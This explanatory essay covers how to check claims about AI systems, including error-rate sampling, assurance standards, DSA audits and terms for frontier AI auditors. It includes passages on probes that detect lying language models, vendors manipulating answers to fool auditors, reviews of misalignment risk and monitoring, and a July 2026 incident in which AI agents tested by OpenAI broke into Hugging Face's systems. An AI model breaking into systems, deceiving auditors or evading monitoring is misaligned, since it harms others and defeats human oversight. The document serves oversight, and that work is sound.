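
| Errors allowed | Urgent claims needed to support "at most 1%" | Chance that a system with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
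| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The city has to choose a row before it sees any results. If it started with 299 claims, found an error and kept adding claims until the results were good enough, it would give a bad system extra chances to pass. A buyer can do the same calculation before accepting a vendor's system.

Now suppose the city checks 300 urgent claims and finds three errors. The observed rate is exactly 1%, and the city may be tempted to announce that it has met its target. But a somewhat worse system could easily have made only three errors in this particular sample. To find the upper limit, the city looks for the error rate at which three or fewer errors in 300 would happen only 5% of the time. It adds up the chances of zero, one, two and three errors and solves for *p*:

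Σ (from *k* = 0 to 3) of C(300, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(300 − *k*) = 0.05

Here C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims out of 300. The answer is about 0.026, so the true error rate could plausibly be 2.6%. In a city with 10,000 urgent claims a year, that would mean 260 misplaced households instead of 100. The result doesn't show that the system breaks the criterion either. The city should report that it checked 300 claims, found three errors and can't yet show that the system meets the criterion.

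### What the sample has to look like

The calculation assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that getting one right doesn't make the system more likely to get another right. Suppose a local charity fills in its clients' claims from a template, and the 300 sampled claims turn out to be 30 batches of ten near-copies. If the system gets one claim in a batch right, it will probably get all ten right. The city then has closer to 30 independent cases than 300, and with 30 cases the upper limit after zero errors is 9.5% instead of 1%. Drawing claims at random from the whole six months makes it less likely that the sample will contain so many near-copies.

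The sample must also resemble real use. A vendor might test its system on typed claims in fluent English, while many of the city's most desperate residents write by hand or in a second language. Even a random sample of real claims may contain few from any one group. If only 20 of the 299 were handwritten and the system got all 20 right, its error rate on handwritten claims could be as high as 14%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists can apply the rule of three to age and gender subgroups in the same way.

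Finding the urgent claims will probably take the most work. The city has to search the slow queue as well as the fast one, because the errors it is worried about are in the slow one. If one claim in ten is urgent, caseworkers have to read about 3,000 claims to find 299 urgent ones. They will also disagree about whether some claims are urgent. When the target is 1%, a few wrong judgements can matter as much as the system's mistakes, so the city should record the disagreements and have a third person settle them.

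### Evidence about process and about outcomes

A good sample shows how the system performed between January and June, but not how it will perform in September, when the vendor updates the model or the council changes the rules on emergency housing. For that, the city needs evidence about its process: who approves an update, whether anyone repeats the test afterwards, and who would notice if urgent claims began to pile up in the slow queue.

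Process evidence has the opposite weakness. The city could have a signed approval form for every update and still misplace one urgent claim in ten. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon examine both process and outcomes because each alone gives an incomplete picture of quality. They don't claim to have shown that a good process causes good outcomes, and they say proving it would take long studies in several fields. The UK government also recommends combining methods, using numerical tests for what can be measured objectively, such as an error rate, and qualitative assessment for less certain matters, such as a system's wider effects on society.

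Accountants make a similar distinction when they plan their tests. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit of the social media platform X, divides them into control testing, which assesses how well the company's own controls work, and substantive testing, which looks for errors in the results. Suppose the city has a control under which a caseworker rereads 50 claims from the slow queue every week. A control test would check that the caseworker did this each week and moved any urgent claims. A substantive test would have someone else decide a sample of claims afresh.

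If the controls are weak, the checker has to do more substantive testing. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 23 platforms and search engines. At the online retailer Zalando, controls were often in place, but the auditors never found the controls alone good enough to support an opinion.

The first DSA audits suggest that checkers who rely too heavily on process may miss important risks. The largest platforms must assess the risks that their own services create, and an auditor then checks whether they did so properly. A platform could complete every step of such an assessment and still overlook its most important risk. Holznagel read EY's audit of YouTube's assessment and found that EY had inspected the scoring criteria, thresholds and reasoning behind each risk, but it was unclear whether EY had questioned any of them or made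 its own judgement about the risks.

Holznagel also thought the auditors did too little testing. EY described inspecting one report to check that Facebook sends a receipt to people who report illegal content. By the city's formula, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. This criticism is a little unfair to EY, because an automatic receipt presumably works the same way each time, but it would be fair if someone tested the city's system with a single case.

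*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) gives rules of thumb for deciding how much weight evidence deserves. It is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on anything other than historical accounts. Evidence is usually more reliable if it comes from outside the organisation. A checker who watches a control in operation learns more than one who asks about it, and a record made at the time is better than a later recollection. These rules have exceptions. For example, an outsider may be ignorant or biased.

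Under these rules, a vendor's letter stating that its system is accurate is weak support for the city's claim. The IAASB says written statements from the organisation can't replace other evidence that the checker could reasonably expect to get.

### Checking a whole system step by step

Kim and colleagues turned the combination of process and outcomes into a procedure for outside checkers.

The checker begins by finding the people who fill six roles. Leaders set the goals, designers turn a policy need into a technical problem, and developers build the model. Deployers test it and fit it into existing work, and end-users act on its output. The people the model affects, or their representatives, fill the sixth role. In the invented city, the head of benefits is a leader, the caseworkers are end-users and the claimants are the people affected. The developers work for the vendor, so the checker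 may have trouble reaching them.

The checker then interviews these people about each stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring. A chart of responsibilities shows how closely each role is involved in each stage, so the checker knows whom to question about what. For example, the developers should be able to explain how they chose the training data, while the caseworkers can better describe what they do when they think the system is wrong. The checker also collects artefacts, meaning the data, source code, models and documents the project produced.

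The checker then uses a "maturity matrix", a scoring guide with 41 subcategories such as technical feasibility, data collection and monitoring. The checker grades each subcategory twice, using the interviews to grade the process and the artefacts to grade the outcomes. The four grades are lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. One subcategory covers what happens if the model causes harm. A team is lagging on process if it hasn't considered the question, and basic if it has but never thought about turning the model off. On outcomes, a team with a procedure for going back to an earlier version earns a basic grade even if nobody has tried it. For an intermediate grade, the team must have tested the procedure and given people roles in it.

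Finally, the checker combines the levels into a grade for each stage and one for the whole system.

| Overall grade | Meaning | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate access to perform the evaluation | The checker lacks the access to rate at least one subcategory |
| 2 | Adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations | At least one subcategory is lagging |
| 3 | The system meets baseline expectations, without evidence of best practice | At least one subcategory is basic and none is lower |
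| 4 | The system meets best practice | Every subcategory is intermediate or industry-leading |

The weakest subcategory decides the overall grade, so an organisation can't make up for a lack of monitoring with excellent documentation. But a system with one lagging subcategory gets the same grade as one lagging in all 41, and a reader has to look at the grades for each stage to tell them apart. The report also recommends improvements for each low-scoring subcategory, based on what the next level up requires.

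Because inadequate access gets the lowest grade, an organisation can't get a better one by withholding its worst documents. Other methods are more lenient. KPMG (2026) reported in a system card from its Australian firm that it couldn't test data integrity because it had no access to the data behind a third-party model, but it still scored the system for safety, reliability and sustainability. Under the Carnegie Mellon rules, that gap would probably have put the whole system in grade 1.

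The stricter rule protects readers better, but it could make the grades useless for organisations that buy their AI. If vendors routinely keep their training data secret, careful and careless buyers will all end up in grade 1. Three of the experts the Carnegie Mellon researchers interviewed suggested changes for companies that use somebody else's model, such as skipping or replacing some stages.

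### What the pilots found

Kim and colleagues tried their procedure on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people who had worked on the first tool and seven people, including three end-users, about the second. The interviews lasted one to two hours.

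The problems they uncovered were mostly about why and how people had built the systems. The company had started its tagging tool partly because it was keen to show that it was "doing something in the AI domain", despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. One of the tool's designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

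Staff turnover made the interviews harder, because three successive teams had worked on the housing tool and people struggled to remember old decisions. The researchers concluded that, if money is short, assurance may be most valuable early, when mistakes are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still around. This seems right for a project like the tagging tool, which perhaps shouldn't have been started. But an early check can't measure an error rate, because there isn't yet a system to test.

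The researchers also interviewed six experts: three from financial services, two lawyers from car companies and one director of a non-profit. After a short presentation of the procedure, most thought it was comprehensive and easy for experienced checkers to learn. They disagreed about how likely checkers were to make mistakes with it. One considered it too high-level, and another thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. One of the lawyers couldn't "fathom any organization" from their past work submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business better.

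These are modest tests, and the researchers describe them as exploratory. They used the first pilot to help design the scoring guide before applying it to the same system, so it was bound to fit that system fairly well. The experts judged a presentation and didn't try the procedure themselves. The researchers found them through their own contacts and through referrals. Nobody interviewed the people whom the systems affected, and one housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. (The funding came partly through a Carnegie Mellon centre that PwC, a large accounting firm, sponsors.)

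The researchers collected no information on outcomes in either pilot, which is the biggest gap. They didn't examine the data, the models' recorded performance or the documentation, so they left half of the scoring guide largely untried. If an ordinary checker had been unable to get this material, the procedure's rules would have required the lowest grade. The pilots show that interviews can bring out problems that people inside an organisation know about, but not that the procedure would catch a system that was sending urgent claims to the slow queue without anyone noticing, or that organisations improve after going through it. The researchers say that showing this would take a randomised study over several years.

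### Limited and reasonable assurance

After gathering the evidence, the checker has to say how much it shows. The IAASB defines two levels of assurance by the risk that the checker approves a claim that is materially false. For reasonable assurance, the checker must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows a higher risk and less work, but the checker must still do enough to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

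Suppose the city hires a checker to give limited assurance on its 1% claim. The checker might interview the head of benefits, read the city's own test results and look for unusual changes in the quarterly number of urgent claims. For reasonable assurance, the checker would probably look at monthly figures, test the weekly rereading of the slow queue and have independent caseworkers decide a sample of claims from scratch.

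The conclusion is also worded differently. With reasonable assurance, the checker gives the opinion that the system sorted at most 1% of urgent claims as non-urgent. With limited assurance, the checker reports only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the figure was higher than 1%. Readers can easily miss the difference, but a checker who hasn't looked very hard can truthfully make the second statement.

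Limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarize the work done and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. A limited assurance report usually has to describe the checker's work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does, because readers can't interpret its conclusion without that detail.

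The IAASB says that levels of assurance can't ordinarily be put into numbers, so the city's 95% confidence isn't the same as reasonable assurance. The 95% accounts only for chance in which claims are sampled. It doesn't account for caseworkers who misjudge urgency, a vendor that changes the model halfway through or an official who removes awkward claims from the list before anyone draws the sample. The checker has to use judgement to weigh all of these.

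A checker can give separate conclusions on different parts of a claim, and they don't have to be equally strong. The city might pay for reasonable assurance on the error rate and limited assurance on how it manages updates. Both would apply only to the period that the checker examined. (Some proposals for frontier AI companies use a separate scale of assurance levels.)

Accountants' rules still fit AI only loosely. According to Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, the 2025 standard ISO 42006 sets requirements for people who audit how an organisation manages its AI. It doesn't cover assurance of individual systems, and nobody has yet aligned it with the accountants' standard. A checker working on the city's claim would have to adapt general rules to it.

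### When evidence is missing

Sometimes the checker can't get evidence it needs. The IAASB calls this a scope limitation and gives three sources for it. The cause may be outside anyone's control, such as the accidental destruction of records. It may be timing, if the event the checker needed to observe is already over. Or the organisation may refuse to let the checker carry out a check. If the checker can get adequate evidence in another way, there is no scope limitation. For example, if the vendor won't share its test results, the city can still use its own claims to test the system.

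If nothing can substitute for the missing evidence, the checker must qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. The choice depends on how much the missing evidence could affect. If the possible effects are material but confined to one part of the subject, the checker gives a qualified conclusion, which applies "except for" that part. If the missing evidence could undermine the whole claim, the checker disclaims a conclusion, meaning it says that it hasn't reached one. The table gives invented wordings for the city.

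| Result | Type of conclusion | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence, and the system meets the criterion | Unmodified | In our opinion, the system sorted at most 1% of urgent claims as non-urgent from January to June. |
| No evidence on one part of the claims | Qualified | Except for handwritten claims, which we could not test because the city had destroyed the originals, in our opinion the system sorted at most 1% of urgent claims as non-urgent from January to June. |
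| Too little evidence to judge the claim as a whole | Disclaimer | The vendor kept no record of how the system sorted claims before May. We therefore do not express a conclusion on the period from January to June. |
| Enough evidence, and the system fails the criterion by a wide margin | Adverse | The system sorted more than 1% of urgent claims as non-urgent from January to June. |

A disclaimer and an adverse conclusion mean different things, but published reports don't always keep them apart. In its 2025 audit of X, BDO aimed to give reasonable assurance on 75 requirements of the DSA. It gave 51 a positive conclusion, with or without comments. Another 14 concerned situations that hadn't arisen, so BDO looked only at how X had designed its processes. BDO didn't test the remaining ten, which the European Commission was investigating. It said it lacked documents on the reasons for the investigation,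 so it couldn't identify all the risks or design suitable tests.

BDO wrote that without those ten requirements its overall opinion would have been "Positive with comments". The opinion it gave was "Negative", although it hadn't found X in breach of any requirement. Its explanation reads like a disclaimer, since it says that BDO couldn't get enough evidence to form a conclusion. Someone who saw only the overall opinion would probably think that X had failed its audit. KPMG points out that the auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same obstacle and gave no overall opinion.

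The overall opinions in the 23 reports that KPMG compared had the same weakness as the Carnegie Mellon grades and were not much more informative. Nineteen of the opinions were negative, even though only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, because under the EU's rules one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative.

It is also debatable whether the Commission's investigations should have stopped the auditors. Writing about the previous year's audits, Holznagel finds nothing in the law that lets auditors skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and thinks these are the duties where an audit would matter most. In those audits, EY left out more than a dozen of Facebook's obligations while stating that the company had cooperated fully. X had a different auditor that year, FTI Consulting, which went ahead despite an open investigation and reported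 that it had seen no evidence of "robust and effective" risk assessments. Holznagel's argument seems stronger, because an auditor can gather evidence even if it might reach a different view from the regulator's.

The place where a limitation appears also matters. In the YouTube audit, EY declined to give any assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms, and Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. EY had looked at some aspects of the algorithms, comparing the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system, which chooses what users see next, with YouTube's published description. But the recommender system is a large part of what outsiders worry about, and EY put its disclaimer under the heading "Inherent limitations", which accountants normally use for general cautions, such as the risk that a control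 may stop working in future. A reader looking for what the opinion leaves out could easily skip that section.

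## Choosing an independent checker and agreeing on access

Many gaps in a checker's opinion result from the terms of the engagement. Before the work starts, the checker and the organisation agree on who pays, what the checker may see, how long it has, and who can edit or block the report. Readers also need to know these terms, because a careful checker working on bad terms can produce an accurate opinion that is almost useless.

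Suppose the vendor of the city's benefits system offers to arrange an independent check. It will hire a firm it has used before, lend the firm a copy of the system for a week, and send the city the report once the vendor's lawyers have read it. The city would do better to hire the checker itself, even though accepting the offer would save money. The vendor could drop the firm next year if it disliked the result, a week is probably too short to read 3,000 claims, and the lawyers might remove the part about handwritten claims. Even if the city hired the checker, the check wouldn't be fully independent. The city also has an interest in a favorable report, because it has already bought the system and answers to claimants for it.

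### Who appoints and pays

The organisation being checked often pays for the check. Large platforms pay for their own audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, and employers do the same under New York City's hiring law. A checker that wants the same client next year has a reason to be gentle, and a client can approach several firms and pick the most lenient.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the companies with the most advanced models disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and people moving between the industry and its auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A non-profit body, modelled on the one that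 oversees accounting firms in the United States, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

Several of the proposal's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits, though the safeguards would also restrict them.

A checker can also refuse the company's money. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, takes no cash from AI companies, but it still needs them to give it access. As long as that access is voluntary, the company chooses its checker even when it pays nothing. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and works closely with METR, declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute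 for testing.

### Assurance levels for frontier companies

Accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance by how much work the checker does. Brundage and colleagues suggest a separate scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors take less of what the company tells them on trust, so they need more access.

| Level | What auditors can assess | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
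|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The least access; auditors rely heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as a whole | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
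| AAL-4 | The same range, and whether the company has seriously deceived its auditors | Enough to rule out such deception | Not yet feasible |

The non-public information might include a model's internals, records of how the company trained it and divided up its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. The checks go beyond the model because a company can cause harm without releasing anything. For example, thieves might steal an unreleased model or the company's own staff might use it carelessly, and a test of the public product would miss both.

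To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If some material is too sensitive even for that, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditors. The auditors would then have to trust that system, which seems to be a problem if the audit is about whether AI systems deserve trust.

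Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but shouldn't influence the conclusions. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or redacted version. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would lapse when one of them stopped being true. For example, if an auditor had approved a model on the assumption that only 200 employees could use it, the approval would expire when the company gave customers access to the model.

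AAL-4 is a very demanding standard. Financial auditors still miss frauds even with a legal right to see a company's books, and an AI company can hide things in far more places than its books.

### What more access buys

Companies have some good reasons to resist giving checkers access. Even people who can only query a model and read its answers can sometimes extract its training data or use the answers to train a copy, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The paper examines how much access a checker needs, and whether more data or computing power can make up for less access.

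They measured access by how far into a neural network the checker can see. With black-box access, the checker sees only the output. The next level adds the raw score behind the output, or the probabilities behind each word. Further levels add the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output and moving back towards the input.

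The researchers simulated the checker with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do the audit. They varied the level of access (*ℓ*), the number of queries (*n*), and the number of parameters in the probe (*p*), which stood in for computing power. For every combination, they tried several probe designs and kept the best score, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*). They could then draw a curve through all the combinations with the same score. If a curve runs from deep access with few queries to shallow access with many queries, the checker can trade one for the other. If increasing one of the three never improves the score, the checker has no reason to bargain for more of it.

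| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe size, in parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detecting lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

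The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0] |

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for person *x*, *A* is the person's group, and E is the average. The researchers rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. Additional queries improved the estimates more than seeing the model's internals did.

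Basic statistics helps to explain why. Suppose a hiring tool passes about half the applicants in each group, and a checker sends *n* test applications, half from each group. If the checker simply compares the two pass rates, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.25 / (*n*/2) + 0.25 / (*n*/2)) = 1 / √*n*

With 100 applications this is 0.1, as large as the gap in the earlier example, where a tool passed 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. With 10,000 applications it falls to 0.01. Looking inside the tool does little to make up for a shortage of test applicants.

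In the second task, the probe had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer to a query with its answer to a different one. For example, a checker might ask how a hiring tool scores an applicant aged 58, and the vendor might send back the score for a similar applicant aged 30. With outputs alone, the probe scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. The score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Access to hidden layers improved the score, and the early layers helped most, presumably because they still carry a lot of detail about the input.

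This finding weakens the case for relying on answers that a vendor has collected and passed on. Access to hidden layers may not solve the problem, since a vendor willing to swap the scores might also falsify the values from those layers. It is safer for the checker to run the model directly.

For the third task, the researchers used honest and dishonest replies from four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe given 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. A company worried about customers' privacy might therefore prefer to reveal one layer and withhold 2,900 conversations.

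The probes' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that weren't in their training, so given one lie and one honest reply, a probe would pick out the lie only about two times in three. Deeper access didn't always help with these new lies, although larger probes did. A checker that reports a lie detector's score should therefore say which kinds of lie it tested, because a real model might tell other kinds.

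Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which one team could see a model's weights and training data and another could only send it queries. The first team found the objective that the organisers had hidden in the model, and the second didn't.

The exchange rates won't carry over to a real negotiation. The target models in two of the three tasks were small classifiers, and the researchers generated synthetic training data for the fairness task. They also had the true answers and every level of access, which no real checker has. The scores are only a lower bound on what a checker could achieve, because someone may invent a better probe. The general lesson still seems sound. A checker looking for bias can accept black-box access if it gets plenty of queries, but one that suspects the company or the model of deception should insist on access to the model's internals.

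### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary even between the same two organisations. In September, METR (2026) published a short assessment of whether the model Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The assessment relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and the agreed text appeared in Anthropic's document about the model.

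METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August. One part covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and the other covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR had also reviewed earlier Anthropic reports in March and May.

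*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

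Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made small changes in response to the company's comments but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because the reviewers know it exists. Still, this review is critical enough to suggest that METR didn't hold back much.

The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders learn from this that the monitoring is weaker than it looks, but they can't judge how much weaker.

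The work on AI research was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens (the units in which companies sell use of their models), which it used mostly to analyse the data.

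METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Bot Mutiny summarises the other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

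Access to the private version of the risk report also let METR compare it with the public one. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but people who saw only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

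### Redactions

For the November work, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. It let METR freely state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR used this right and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

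Unlike in an ordinary scope limitation, METR had the evidence and only its readers lacked it. This difference matters less than it might seem, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it all together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

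The most detailed evidence that remained public was a growth rate based on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR seemed to be implying that the redacted material contained a stronger case, but outsiders can't judge whether it does without seeing that material.

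METR has published under lighter restrictions. It wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as part of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside the four companies. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but none had editorial control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to write, and any organisation that commissions a check could ask for one.

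### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through seven questions that the two sides had agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

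It's unclear how much these terms affected the findings, but each one limited what the investigators could discover. Six days left little time to follow up anything unexpected. Agreed questions give an investigation focus, but they also let the company help decide what to leave out, when it knows far more about the incident than the investigators do. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust their scope as issues emerge. Without access to the main model, the investigators couldn't check for themselves how it behaves.

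OpenAI didn't have to report the incident under California's SB 53 either, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The investigation was therefore much better than the law required.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) defends the openness of METR's report. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. The report included an appendix on its methods, though METR didn't share its code or the prompts it used to analyse the evidence. Cotra claims that a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as Cotra can. This may be true of the evidence METR collected, but readers know no more than METR did about anything outside the seven questions.

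### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who make only short visits can't easily check whether a company keeps its promises all year. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whatever other companies did.

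Under the first arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees got company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators are to see the information and report their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise, hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

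Under these terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It kept the right to require some redactions of sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI signed first-phase agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than employee-level access. Each assessor gets selected materials for a particular project. For example, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.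 It can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

Apollo's terms are unusually detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will list the questions the team couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's offhand remark quoted as company policy, but it also makes interviews less useful for finding things the company would rather not confirm.

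Goodfire studies what happens inside neural networks. Its assessments will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well improve the models, but outsiders shouldn't count it as a check on OpenAI.

| Engagement | People and time | What the checker could use | The company's power over the report |
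|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Ten business days with the model | Anthropic's data, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests | Could review and edit the text |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic (October) | A lightweight review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic (November) | About 2.5 full-time staff for over eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |
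| METR on the OpenAI incident (August) | Three people for six days | Evidence on seven agreed questions; no queries to the main model | Could redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI (from November) | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | May request redactions of confidential information, and may decline to confirm what staff say |

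### Whether METR can hold Anthropic to account

A few days after Amodei's proposal, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors couldn't work under those conditions, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside. Gyges also points out that free tokens are worth money. METR's funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, which got the money from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic.

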